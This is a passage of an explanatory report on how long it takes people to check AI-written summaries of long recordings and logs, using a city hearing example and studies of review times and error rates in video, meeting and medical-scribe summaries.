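# The cost of human verification when AI summarizes recordings and logs that people have not watched or read

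## Checking a summary of a recording the reader has not watched

Language models now summarize hours of meetings, medical consultations, lectures, sales calls, security footage and public hearings in a page of text, often within minutes of the end of the recording. When a lot depends on the summary, someone has to check it by finding the passages in the recording that relate to each statement, playing them, and judging whether they match. This checking takes just as long however quickly the model wrote the summary. Machine logs raise the same difficulty. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, may produce thousands of lines of logs and a one-paragraph report.

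In an invented but ordinary example, a city planning commission holds a three-hour public hearing on a proposed battery storage plant. A model turns the video into a summary of 20 claims, each a statement that a reader can check on its own. Four of the claims are that the fire chief asked for a second access road, that the developer offered $250,000 for road repairs, that a resident warned of noise above the city's legal limit, and that the commission voted 4 to 3 to postpone. A reporter who did not attend the hearing wants to use the summary. The video is on the city's website, but she has not watched it.

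### How a recording becomes 20 claims

A common approach is to work from a transcript, as in OpenAI's *Build a Speaker-Aware Meeting Intelligence Pipeline with Audio Diarization* (2026), a worked example for software developers. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and diarization splits the text by voice, so that each segment has a speaker label, a start time and an end time. Code gives every segment a fixed identifier. A language model then reads the labelled transcript and fills in set fields, such as decisions, risks and action items. For each item, it must give a segment's identifier and quote words from that segment. Software can confirm that the segment exists and contains those words. Deciding whether the words support the item takes judgement, and OpenAI advises developers to have a person review any output that lacks evidence or carries medium or high risk.

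This design has small limitations for a public hearing. Speaker labels stay generic ("speaker_0") unless the developer supplies short voice clips of named people, and the service accepts at most four clips. It also limits audio files to 25 MB, so the city would have to heavily compress a three-hour recording or split it, and labels do not carry over from one file to the next. The service does not process the video images.

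Other models take the video itself as input. In the default mode that Google describes for its Gemini models, software extracts one frame per second, adds the soundtrack and a timestamp for every second, and puts all of this in the model's context window, which is the input it can process at once. Each second of video takes about 100 tokens, the units of text, image or sound that models process and vendors charge for. A window of a million tokens holds up to three hours of video at this setting, or one hour at the higher resolution, which helps with fine print. Google warns that one frame per second may miss detail in rapid motion or quick scene changes. Planning hearings have little fast motion, so resolution probably matters more there. The distances on the developer's site plan, for example, may be legible only at the higher resolution.

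Google also offers an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves around the timeline and loads only the parts of the transcript, images or sound that seem relevant to the request. Google recommends this mode for long videos and reports that it uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves quality by about 7%. However, a summary of a hearing made this way may be based on only part of the recording, which matters to anyone checking it.

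Another design cuts the footage into short pieces. In the system behind NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Performance*, one model describes each ten-second chunk and another merges the descriptions into a summary. The merging model receives only the descriptions, so it has no information about anything they leave out.

All of this is cheap. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, the company's most capable model has cost $4 per million input tokens since December 1, 2026, and Google Cloud lists the same price for text, images, video and audio. An hour of video is about 360,000 tokens, or $1.44. The hearing would cost about $4.30 to read at the default resolution and $13 at the high one. The written summary adds a few cents, or more if the model reasons at length first. By Google's per-second figures, the hearing comes to slightly more than a million tokens, and Argon's window of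 1,048,576 tokens has to hold the input, the reasoning and the answer, so the city would have to split the video or use the agentic mode.

Processing times vary more than prices. In NVIDIA's tests on warehouse footage, the fastest hardware processed a one-hour video in about 65 seconds with eight processors and 265 seconds with one. *VideoTrail* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that breaks a YouTube video into a hierarchy of titled and summarized segments. It took about 15.5 minutes to process a three-hour documentary and produced some 600 segments. TwelveLabs, which sells video search, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that indexing takes 30–40% of a video's duration. At that rate, indexing the hearing would take around an hour, and the reporter would not need to do anything during that time.

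### Support, truth and omission

Suppose the resident did tell the commission that the plant would break the noise limit, but the city's noise study shows that it would not. The claim that the resident gave this warning is supported, because its source, the video, confirms it. Checking for support takes only the summary and the recording. To discover that the warning itself is false, the reporter needs the noise study, and replaying the video will not help her. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes how fact-checking systems assess truth: they pick out statements worth checking, retrieve evidence from trusted sources, compare the two and explain the verdict.

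Whether a recording supports a summary can depend on a few words. If the summary drops "a resident said" and states as fact that the plant will exceed the limit, the recording no longer supports it, because the recording shows only that a resident made the claim.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) defined such distinctions precisely in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, in order to audit an AI search system that cites YouTube videos. They count a claim as supported if it is a valid summary or extraction of the evidence in the video, and they sort the rest by what went wrong. Their categories also fit the hearing. If the fire chief said he would like a second access road and the summary says he demanded one, the claim is overstated. If the summary says forty residents spoke against the plant and the recording gives no such count, in speech or on screen, the claim is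 unverifiable. If the summary reports a 4–3 vote to approve and the recording shows a different result, the claim is contradicted. Other labels cover understatement, misread sarcasm, and claims about events later than the video. In their audit, overstatements and unverifiable details outnumbered contradictions. This is a problem for readers because an exact figure tends to make a claim sound better founded, even when nothing in the video supports it.

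Suppose that two hours into the hearing a commissioner discloses that her brother owns the land next door, and none of the 20 claims mentions it. This is an omission, which means the summary leaves out something important in the source. A summary can still mislead this way when all 20 claims are supported. The reporter could check every claim and never find the disclosure, unless she happened to play that part of the video. What counts as important also depends on the reader. The disclosure may be the reporter's story, but an engineer who wants to know about access roads doesn't need it.

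Checking whether a recording supports a summary's claims takes more work as the number of claims grows, while looking for omissions takes more work as the recording gets longer. To be sure that nothing is missing from a summary of a three-hour recording, a person without other help has to watch all three hours. Comparing the summary with the recording can settle both questions, but fact-checkers need other evidence to determine whether the claims are true.

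### Why a recording is harder to check than a document

People can scan a page for the word they want, but they hear a recording at the speaker's pace. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked people to compare pairs of chatbot replies. Half read the replies, and half heard the same wording in a synthetic voice. A comparison took an average of 136 seconds in audio and 79 in text. Part of the gap arose because the study did not let listeners skip ahead the first time through, whereas a reporter with a video player can.

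Skipping ahead is of limited help in checking a summary. Yeh and colleagues interviewed six people about how they look for things in online videos, and five described a "blind" process of trial and error. Dragging the slider shows pictures without the words, and one of the six singled out lectures as difficult because the picture hardly changes. A hearing filmed by a fixed camera is at least as difficult, because three hours of thumbnails show the same seven people behind the same desk.

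The reporter can check the summary against a transcript, which she can search and skim, but she loses the speakers' voices. Listeners depend on the voice to recognize irony, as Chun and colleagues point out, and without it people often take sarcasm literally. In a transcript, a commissioner's sarcastic "wonderful, another study" reads as a welcome. Speakers also spread a single point over several turns. The developer's lawyer may accept a condition on working hours by saying "fine" to a question from four minutes earlier, so no single passage contains the concession. Chun and colleagues had software judge whether claims in recorded dialogues were true, using only the transcript. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.68 with the previous 15 seconds of talk to 0.71 with the full dialogue. The gain is modest, and judging whether a claim is true is a different task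 from checking a summary.

For each of 100 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues compared which reply listeners preferred with which one readers preferred. The two groups agreed on 53, about as often as they would by chance. Preferring a reply is a looser judgement than deciding whether a recording supports a summary, so the figure is not an error rate for people who check transcripts. But it does suggest that people judge words differently when they read them than when they hear them.

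A transcript leaves out what is on screen. When the developer points at a map and says "the road would go here," the transcript records "here" but not the location. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello say that video is hard to verify partly because images can contradict the spoken words. In their own audit, the models that judged whether a video supported a claim received its transcript, title, description and upload date, so a claim that the search system had read correctly off the screen could have looked unsupported.

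The transcript also gets some words wrong. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can be very low for one person dictating English in a quiet room. The best system in the quiet-English results of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) had a rate of about 4%. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), seven current systems had error rates of 30% to 39% on clean meeting audio and up to 50% with noise, and missing words made up the largest part of the error for every system. The rate for the hearing would probably fall between those for dictation and these meetings, since speakers at a hearing mostly take turns at a microphone, though commissioners do interrupt.

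Which words a transcript gets wrong matters as much as how many. Names, numbers and technical terms, which make up a summary's claims, accounted for roughly two thirds of the transcription errors that *OSynth* (2026) extracted from one system's meeting transcripts. In one passage, the system assigned a task to a person whose name it had made up. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) observes that losing a "not" can reverse a sentence while losing an "um" is harmless, yet the word error rate counts both errors equally. Speaker labels can also be wrong. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes recognition software that joins one person's short remark to another person's longer speech. If the lawyer's "yes, we'd accept that" ends up inside a commissioner's question, the summary may credit the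 concession to the wrong side.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model can correct some of these transcription errors from context while it summarizes. This improves the summary but confuses the person checking it, because the corrected words don't appear in the transcript and look invented. Checking against the transcript also misses any errors the model didn't correct. If the developer said $215,000 but the transcript has $250,000, and the model summarized from that transcript, the reporter who looks up the figure will find that it matches her summary. She can only catch the error by listening to the audio.

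### Reviewers who were in the room

The commission's clerk sat through the hearing. If she checks the same 20 claims the next morning, she can pass many of them without opening the video, because she remembers the fire chief and the vote. She may also notice that the commissioner's disclosure is missing, which the reporter can hardly do. A doctor who reads an AI-written note of a consultation she has just held is in the clerk's position, and so is anyone who reviews the minutes of a meeting they attended. They compare the summary with their memory and go to the recording when the two disagree.

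Memory is an imperfect check. The clerk remembers that the developer offered money for the roads, and she may well miss a wrong figure because the rest of the sentence is familiar. If she decides to replay the passage, having attended the hearing only partly helps her find it. One person Yeh and colleagues interviewed often returned to mathematics videos he had already watched, and still had "to guess where things are" each time. The clerk's memory also helps less as the weeks pass, or if she clerks five hearings a week and begins to confuse them.

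The reporter hasn't watched the recording, so she has nothing to compare the summary with. She can't tell a fluently written false claim from a true one, and to be sure, she has to check each of the 20 claims against the recording. Review times measured on doctors checking notes of their own consultations will therefore tend to understate how long the same check would take her. Those times also don't indicate how many omissions she would miss.

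## How long it takes a person to check one claim

A reporter checking a claim against a recording spends time *l* locating the passage, *v* viewing it and *j* judging whether the summary matches. One claim therefore takes her *l* + *v* + *j*, and *n* claims checked separately take *n*(*l* + *v* + *j*).

She could instead play the whole recording once and judge each claim when its passage comes up. For a recording of length *D* played at speed *r*, this takes *D*/*r* + *nj*. Judging takes the same time under both methods, so separate checks are quicker when *n*(*l* + *v*) is less than *D*/*r*.

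At 1.5 times normal speed, the three-hour hearing takes 120 minutes to play. Suppose the reporter instead checks each claim separately and spends one minute playing video for each. If she finds each passage in 15 seconds, perhaps by searching the transcript for a rare word, a claim takes 1.25 minutes, not counting the time to judge it, and the two methods take equally long at 96 claims. If she needs four minutes to find each passage, a claim takes five minutes and the methods are equal at 24 claims. With 20 claims, separate checks save her 95 minutes if she finds passages in 15 seconds, but only 20 minutes if she needs four minutes for each. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how much the time saved depends on how quickly she can find each passage.

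Doubling the playback speed halves the break-even points, from 144 and 36 claims to 72 and 18. A reporter who is slow to find passages would then do better to watch the whole hearing, but only if she can follow it at double speed. The difference between "fifteen" and "fifty" lasts a fraction of a second, and every rewind uses up some of the time she saved. The right value for *r* is the speed at which she can still judge the claims, including the time spent rewinding. It is probably lower when commissioners interrupt each other than when the developer reads a prepared statement.

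### Claims that are hard to find

Some claims take longer to locate than others. A search for "fire" may lead straight to the fire chief, while the lawyer's concession is spread over several turns and contains no useful word to search for. If 15 of the 20 claims take 15 seconds each to find and the other five take four minutes each, finding and viewing all 20 takes about 44 minutes, and the five hard claims account for 25 of them.

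A claim takes longer to check when no single passage supports it. If the summary says that forty residents spoke against the plant, the reporter has to go through the whole hearing and count. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of being like this. The chance that a 20-claim summary contains at least one is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One full pass of 120 minutes would settle all such claims, so they add an average of 0.64 × 120, or 77 minutes. Not counting the time to judge the claims, the expected total is 102 minutes if the reporter finds the other passages quickly and 177 if she finds them slowly. In the slow case, starting with the full pass would be faster on average, and it would also have shown her the commissioner's disclosure.

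### Measured times: books and short stories

Most of the timing evidence comes from people who checked text. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) paid 14 people to check AI-written summaries of 26 recent books of fiction. The annotators had already read the books for pleasure and could consult the text. A language model had split each summary into single claims. The annotators labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, explained their choice, and quoted evidence where they could. They also commented on each summary as a whole, including what it left out.

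Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, with a standard deviation of more than six hours, and the pay was $200. Checking all 3,158 claims in the study cost $5,200. The average was roughly 5.4 minutes and $1.65 per claim. At that price, checking the reporter's 20 claims would cost $33, compared with about $4.30 for a model to process the video.

Judging seems to have taken up little of the 5.4 minutes, at least for some claims. One annotator could tell immediately whether a claim about a book's themes was right, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Another said that some claims were so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have worked as evidence. For 107 claims, the annotators could cite no evidence either way. The 5.4 minutes also include writing, which the formula leaves out. A reporter checking a claim only for herself can skip the writing, but if an editor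 will ask where the $250,000 figure came from, she has to note the passage.

The annotators could not always reject a claim by pointing to one sentence. Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims by the reasoning needed to refute them. About 37% contradicted something the book states directly. For example, one summary called a relationship a brief affair when the couple were married. Half required indirect reasoning. One summary said that a character stirred up tension with a palace server, which an annotator rejected because the scene showed only that another character was being protective. A claim of this kind takes longer to judge, and its evidence takes longer to read because the reader needs the surrounding scene.

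The 5.4 minutes exclude the time the annotators had already spent reading the books. Kim and colleagues thought it infeasible to pay people to read a long book just to check summaries of it, and a rough calculation supports this. The average book had 121,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words, which takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute. That would add three minutes per claim if spread over five summaries, or 15 minutes per claim for a single summary of 24 claims. The reporter's situation is like the single-summary case, because she has one summary of the hearing and has not seen the recording. Kim and colleagues also couldn't automate the checking, because the language models they tried were unreliable at spotting unfaithful claims.

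People check claims much faster when the source is shorter. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) took human-written summaries of science fiction stories, each about 5,200 words long, and falsified a clause in half of the summaries by changing a name or adding a negation. Annotators then judged whether the clauses were faithful to the stories. Without help, they took a median of 41 seconds per clause and were right 93% of the time.

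For the first five clauses of a summary, however, the median was 116 seconds. When the researchers highlighted the correct sentences in the story, that median fell to 60 seconds, while the overall median stayed at about 40. The difference of almost a minute on the early clauses roughly measures locating time, and it nearly disappeared once the annotators knew the story. Locating time therefore falls as the reviewer works, although the formula treats it as constant. If the reporter checks only three claims, she will spend the longer early time on each of them.

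The median of 41 seconds barely reflects the time it takes to read the story first, about 20 minutes at 250 words a minute, or the extra time that wrong claims take. Krishna and colleagues questioned five annotators from a related part of the study, and almost all of them thought it necessary to read the whole source before judging. Before marking a clause as incorrect, the annotators had to search the source thoroughly, well beyond any highlighted sentences, and nearly all of them used keyword search. Keyword search works on a recording only through its transcript, which may have the keyword wrong.

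Checking clause by clause is laborious, but it makes annotators agree more. When they gave each story summary a single score out of 100, the standard deviation of their scores averaged 18.5 points. The average was 6.8 points when they judged every clause and the researchers averaged the results.

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization, published between 2018 and 2022, and found that 73% included no human evaluation of long summaries. Twenty papers described such evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because both the summaries and the sources were long, and thirteen cited a need for experts. Most of the 44 papers that did include it covered fewer than 50 summaries. The sources in the datasets they used averaged between about 1,300 and 7,600 words, while a three-hour hearing, at 150 spoken words a minute, has about 27,000.

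### Measured times when software finds the evidence

If locating the evidence takes up so much of a check, software that points to it should save a lot of time. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) tested such a tool on claims about data. Experts at the International Energy Agency spend months checking the figures in its yearly report, which is more than 600 pages long. Three experts checked each of the 1,539 statistical claims in the 2018 edition. To confirm that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, an expert has to find the right table among hundreds, pick the right rows and years, and write a query that computes the growth rate. The tool proposes the table, rows and formula, and the expert confirms or corrects them.

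Seven of the agency's experts each spent 20 minutes checking the same list of claims, a quarter of which contained errors the researchers had added. The three who used their usual spreadsheets and databases checked seven claims on average, and the four who had the tool checked 23. Not counting skipped claims, each check took an average of 2.9 minutes without the tool and 52 seconds with it. The experts with the tool wrongly rejected a few correct claims but did not accept any false ones.

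The test favored the tool because the researchers had trained it on the agency's earlier checks and drew the test claims from the ten most common types of formula. They also simulated a team of three checking a whole report with a tool that started untrained. The time fell from 4.1 weeks to 1.7, so the tool's advantage doesn't depend entirely on the choice of claims.

The tool also plans the order of the work. It counts the time needed to skim a section only once, however many claims the section contains, so grouping claims that appear close together lowers its time estimate. A reporter can group claims by hand if she sorts the 20 claims by when they come up in the hearing. She can then check three claims from the developer's presentation with one search, and some of the minutes of video she watches will cover more than one claim.

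Two studies from 2026 timed people who had AI help to find the evidence. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI agents that the team wrote with the help of a language model. For each of 1,078 questions, one of seven graduate students on the team judged whether the question was clear, whether the cited research papers supported the answer, and whether the labels pointed to the right sections of those papers. GPT-5.4 had already written a guide that split the answer into claims and compared each with the papers. The median review took 88 seconds.

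This figure is probably too low for open-ended checking. Park and colleagues told the students to spend at most three minutes on a question and to flag it if it needed more. They also left out 187 of the 1,204 recorded reviews because these lasted over five minutes and they assumed the student had walked away. If all 187 had been real work, the mean would have been at least 128 seconds instead of the reported 97. Individual students' median times ranged from 56 to 211 seconds.

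*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest times. At the University of Illinois Chicago, an AI agent searched databases and the web for evidence of what ten medical researchers had achieved, such as grants, clinical guidelines and press coverage. For each of the agent's 507 findings, two staff members independently opened the source, then accepted, edited or rejected the finding. Reviewers took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, with a range of 8.5 to 25. The median number of findings per researcher was 44.5, so each finding took about 19 seconds.

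In nineteen seconds, a reviewer can open a grant record and see that the name and amount are right, but can hardly read an article. The two reviewers also disagreed fairly often about which findings to keep, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Of the 93 findings that at least one of them rejected, the other kept 62. Arvan and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to different ideas of what counts as a completed impact and of how large a role in a grant a researcher must have had. They did not measure how many achievements the agent had missed, and the reviewers added none. Staff had estimated that compiling one record by hand takes 15 hours, but nobody timed it.

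Applied to the reporter's 20 claims, these rates give very different totals.

| Study | What people checked | Help with locating | Time per item | Time for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Claims about books they had read, with written evidence | None | 5.4 min | 109 min |
| Karagiannis and colleagues | Statistical claims, by hand | None | 2.9 min | 57 min |
| Park and colleagues | Test questions about research papers | AI-written guide | 88 s | 29 min |
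| Karagiannis and colleagues | Statistical claims, with the tool | Proposed tables and queries | 52 s | 17 min |
| Krishna and colleagues | Clauses about short stories | None | 41 s | 14 min |
| Arvan and colleagues | Findings about researchers' careers | Link to a source | 19 s | 6 min |

The figures vary partly because the tasks differed. Kim and colleagues asked for written evidence from a whole book, while Arvan and colleagues asked for a decision about one linked page. All the figures come from checking text or data, so none includes time spent playing a recording. Watching one minute of video per claim would add 20 minutes to any row, minus the time the reviewers spent reading the equivalent passage. For a reporter who starts without links and has not seen the hearing, the times in the lower half of the table are probably too short.

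### The time a summary saves before anyone checks it

Checking makes sense only if it takes less time than the summary saves. *VIBE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the time saved on video. In the study, 243 people answered multiple-choice questions about ten videos each. Some watched the videos, others saw only an AI-written summary of each one, and nobody checked the summaries.

The researchers compared a random summary with the best of five, chosen by one of two scores. To compute the "grounding" score, they deleted keywords from a summary and had a model restore them, once with the video and once without. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of restoring the text correctly with the video to the probability without it, so it is high when the summary depends on what the video shows. The "utility" score similarly measures how much a summary helps a model answer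 the question when parts of the video are hidden.

For clips of roughly four to eight minutes, participants who watched the video answered 74% of the questions correctly and took 202 seconds per clip. Those given a randomly picked summary answered only 46% correctly and took 87 seconds. Accuracy rose to 59% with summaries picked for grounding, which took 72 seconds, and to 65% with summaries picked for utility, which took 66 seconds. The grounding figures are a fairer guide to real use, because calculating the utility score requires the correct answer, which a real reader doesn't have. Each group had only about 17 people, and individual times varied widely.

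Summaries therefore saved a little over two minutes per clip but lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points. If a participant needs 15 seconds to find the relevant footage, a minute to view it and 30 seconds to judge the claim, one check takes 105 seconds. The participant could check one claim per clip and still save time, but checking a second would make using the summary slower than watching the video.

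The viewers' 202 seconds are also shorter than the shortest clip, which was 221 seconds long. Many of them must have skipped ahead, sped up the video or answered before the end. Someone with a particular question doesn't need to watch everything, so comparing a summary with a full viewing overstates the time the summary saves.

The results differed on two other sets of videos. Participants who had to assign five-minute conference talks to one of 12 research areas did better with summaries (28% to 38% correct) than with the talks themselves (24%), and were at least three times as fast. But summaries should work well for sorting talks by topic, so this result is weak evidence about checking exact claims. For traffic clips of two to ten seconds, participants needed 49 seconds to watch a clip and answer four questions about it, compared with 79 to 137 seconds when they used a summary.

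A summary saves more time when the recording is longer. If the reporter reads the summary of the hearing in three minutes instead of watching for 120, she saves 117 minutes. If each passage takes a minute to watch and half a minute to judge, she can check 66 claims in that time when she finds passages in 15 seconds, but only 21 when finding each one takes four minutes. At the slower rate, checking her 20 claims would take 110 minutes, so she would save only seven minutes compared with watching the hearing and taking her own notes.

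### One reviewer for a city's council meetings

Vikram Oberoi, a software engineer, has faced this problem since February 2024 on citymeetings.nyc, his website covering New York City Council meetings, which often last two to ten hours. Software transcribes each meeting, and language models identify the speakers and divide the meeting into "chapters", usually no longer than five minutes. A chapter might cover one resident's testimony or one exchange between a council member and an official. Each chapter has a title, a summary and the matching video clip.

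This format removes most of the time spent finding the right part of the recording, since every summary comes with its own few minutes of it. There is still a lot to review. Oberoi told the podcast Value Driven Data Science that a meeting can have 100 to 200 chapters and that he tries to review all of them, skimming where he can. He also checks the speakers' names and the summary of the whole meeting. Before the model extracts the chapters, he spends about five minutes marking where the opening remarks, agency testimony, council questions and public testimony begin. He found that this made every later step work much better, so it probably saves more than five minutes of corrections.

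Oberoi sorts the errors he finds into three classes, which take different amounts of work to catch. Many come from the transcription service, such as "nitro" for NYCHA, the city's housing authority. Anyone who knows the city can spot that without playing the video. Other errors occur when a summary includes material from an earlier part of the meeting that the model received as background. Such a summary may read perfectly well, so the reviewer has to compare it with the chapter to notice the error. The third class, outright invention, had become very rare by the time of the 2024 interview. Oberoi expected to need reviewers who know the local issues for other cities.

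Oberoi's published figures show how quickly chapters appeared after a meeting, which includes transcription and processing as well as review. In May 2024 he had a large backlog of unpublished meetings. By mid-August, after a summer of work on the software, the citymeetings.nyc newsletter reported that every meeting from the previous two weeks had gone up the same day or the next. In one week that autumn, the council held 15 meetings totaling more than 40 hours, and citymeetings.nyc (2024) published all of them on the day they took place. In the conference talk *A year of using AI*, Oberoi (2025) described changing his approach so that he could cover 5 to 20 hours of proceedings on the same day.

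Forty hours of meetings make at least 480 five-minute chapters. One person would need about 12 hours to review them at 88 seconds each, the time Park and colleagues measured, or two and a half hours at 19 seconds each. Review would take 43 hours at the book study's rate of 5.4 minutes per claim, even if each chapter contained only one claim. One person could publish the same day only by checking most chapters lightly, which fits Oberoi's account of skimming. On the site, Oberoi acknowledges that errors sometimes appear and asks readers to report them.

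Oberoi told the podcast that reading up to 200 chapters per meeting would not scale, and he was recording the errors he found so that a language model could eventually take over part of the review. He was the only reviewer, and when he started a new job, citymeetings.nyc stopped publishing council meetings for one summer and promised to resume in September. It kept its 24-hour turnaround only for the city's Charter Revision Commission, which had hired the site to cover its hearings.

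## How often summaries of recordings are wrong, and what they leave out

How much of her afternoon the reporter should spend checking depends on how many of the 20 claims are likely to be wrong. Published error figures for AI summaries range from under 1% of facts to 96.5% of notes. Part of that range comes from differences between systems and recordings, but much of it comes from what researchers counted and how strictly.

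### Claims that cite YouTube videos

The largest audit on video is by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, who put about 2,100 questions on health, economics and general knowledge to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that searches YouTube and links the claims in its answers to videos. They took 11,943 claims from the answers, each citing a single video. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2) then used the same instructions to judge whether each video supported its claim.

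Grok marked 3.7% to 6.5% of the claims as unsupported, depending on the subject. The range was 3.8% to 6.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12.2% to 18.7% for GPT-5.2. At the lowest of these rates, the reporter could expect fewer than one unsupported claim among the 20 in her summary, and at the highest, almost four. If errors are independent, her summary has a 53% chance of containing at least one at the lowest rate and a 98% chance at the highest.

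These rates may overstate how often a summary of a single hearing is wrong. A search system can cite an irrelevant video or misreport a relevant one, and the audit could not separate these errors. The first error cannot occur when a model is given only one recording to summarize.

The judges disagreed mostly about how far a paraphrase may depart from its source. GPT-5.2 used the label "overstated" for 60% to 66% of the claims it rejected, while the other two mostly used "unverifiable". Without the overstatements, GPT-5.2's rate of 18.7% on general-knowledge questions falls to 7.4%, close to the other judges' highest rates. Contradictions made up only 4% to 19% of the unsupported claims. Two people also labeled 203 of the claims between them. One of them accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged and rejected 14 that Grok had passed, so this person's standard was between the two models'.

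Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suspect that the unverifiable details come from what the model learned in training. Such additions are hard to notice because they fit the subject. A model trained on a lot of zoning law might add a noise limit of 55 decibels to its summary of a hearing where nobody gave a number, and that figure would look ordinary. A contradiction is more likely to be noticed, since it may conflict with another claim in the summary or with something the reader already knows.

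The audit also used logistic regression to relate features of each claim to its odds of being wrong, holding the other features constant. The odds of an error were between 5 and 21 times lower for a claim whose nouns all appeared in the video's transcript, title or description than for a claim with none of its nouns there, depending on the subject and the judge. Claims close in meaning to some passage of the transcript were also less likely to be wrong, and long claims were more likely to be. A reporter who is short of time could therefore start with the long claims and those whose wording does not appear in the transcript. This method is limited, because the features explained only a modest part of the variation in errors. The judges had also read the same transcripts that the regression used, so a claim that Gemini had correctly read off the screen would do badly both with the judges and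 in the comparison with the transcript.

To see how much the missing pictures mattered, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the video for 997 pairs, chosen so that about half of the claims had looked unsupported from the text. With the video, about 125 more claims counted as supported, or roughly a quarter of those that had looked unsupported. The fraction is only a rough guide, because the sample was not random and Gemini 3 Flash comes from the same family as the model under audit. Still, someone who checks claims about a hearing with maps and slides against the transcript will probably reject some that are right.

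### Short clips and long meetings

Models have more trouble when the facts are mostly in the picture. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), Hoeben-Kuil, van Dijck and colleagues collected 120 YouTube clips of things people sue or claim insurance over, such as moldy apartments, car crashes, storm damage and exploding batteries. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the YouTube audit, to summarize the legally relevant facts of each clip in two or three sentences. Two annotators rated every summary, and one person settled the disagreements. The summaries contained a factual error in 45% of cases and left out something legally relevant in 35.8%.

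When 45% of summaries contain an error, the share of claims that are wrong can be much lower. If a summary of two or three sentences makes about five claims, and errors are independent, an error rate of 11% per claim would leave about 45% of summaries with at least one error. An 11% rate is within the range of the YouTube audit.

Summaries of traffic clips were the least accurate. The model often invented the sequence of events and confused left with right, and Hoeben-Kuil and colleagues think this may be because it received only one frame per second. Summaries of clips with a voice-over were more accurate, although the model sometimes repeated the narrator's claims when the footage did not support them. A hearing is mostly talk, so a summary of one should be wrong less often than a summary of a car crash.

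*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a test closer to the reporter's task. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and her team gave four chatbots the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. They asked for short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500, repeated every prompt five times, and compared the results with human-written summaries. ChatGPT-4o, the most reliable of the four, got fewer than 1% of its facts wrong. Three of the four chatbots beat people at short summaries. But the long AI summaries contained only about half of the facts in the long human ones, which had each taken three to four hours to produce.

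A reporter who checked every claim in one of ChatGPT-4o's long summaries would have found few errors, but would still have missed about half of what a colleague included in a summary of their own. Human summaries are an imperfect standard, because two people at the same meeting would also pick different facts. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. The most carefully documented count so far covers products from the summer of 2026.

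### A census of 565 medical notes

An AI scribe drafts the medical note from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were British recordings with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe wrote each note in two formats, and there were 565 notes in all.

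The count had two stages. In the discovery stage, a model compared each note with its transcript 12 times. On eleven passes it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and on the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. In the refutation stage, two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, received the full note and transcript and were told to reject each candidate error if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, about one in ten of the 5,898. They came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. Several passes often found the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The model calls for both stages cost about $530, or less than a dollar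 per note.

Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe gave it as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another note listed a heart test as done when the clinic had not yet booked it. One doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note listed the thumb splint as given to the patient. Mistakes like the last two could easily happen in a summary of a planning hearing, where a lawyer may offer a condition and withdraw it a minute later.

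The scribes had no patient records, which in a clinic would often supply names and dates. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. But the count omits any error that the discovery model did not propose.

Two clinicians then judged samples of the candidates without knowing which ones had survived. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors. The other, who had no other part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians called all 13 genuine. Perhaps the models were too strict by a clinician's standards, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree with any error report they are shown. The samples contained no deliberately false reports, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

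### What the review instruction does to the count

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their strict review instruction had lowered the error count. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again under a lenient instruction. The strict instruction had been to reject any candidate that was a fair paraphrase, a justified inference, a normal documentation habit or medically unimportant, and to reject when in doubt. The lenient instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

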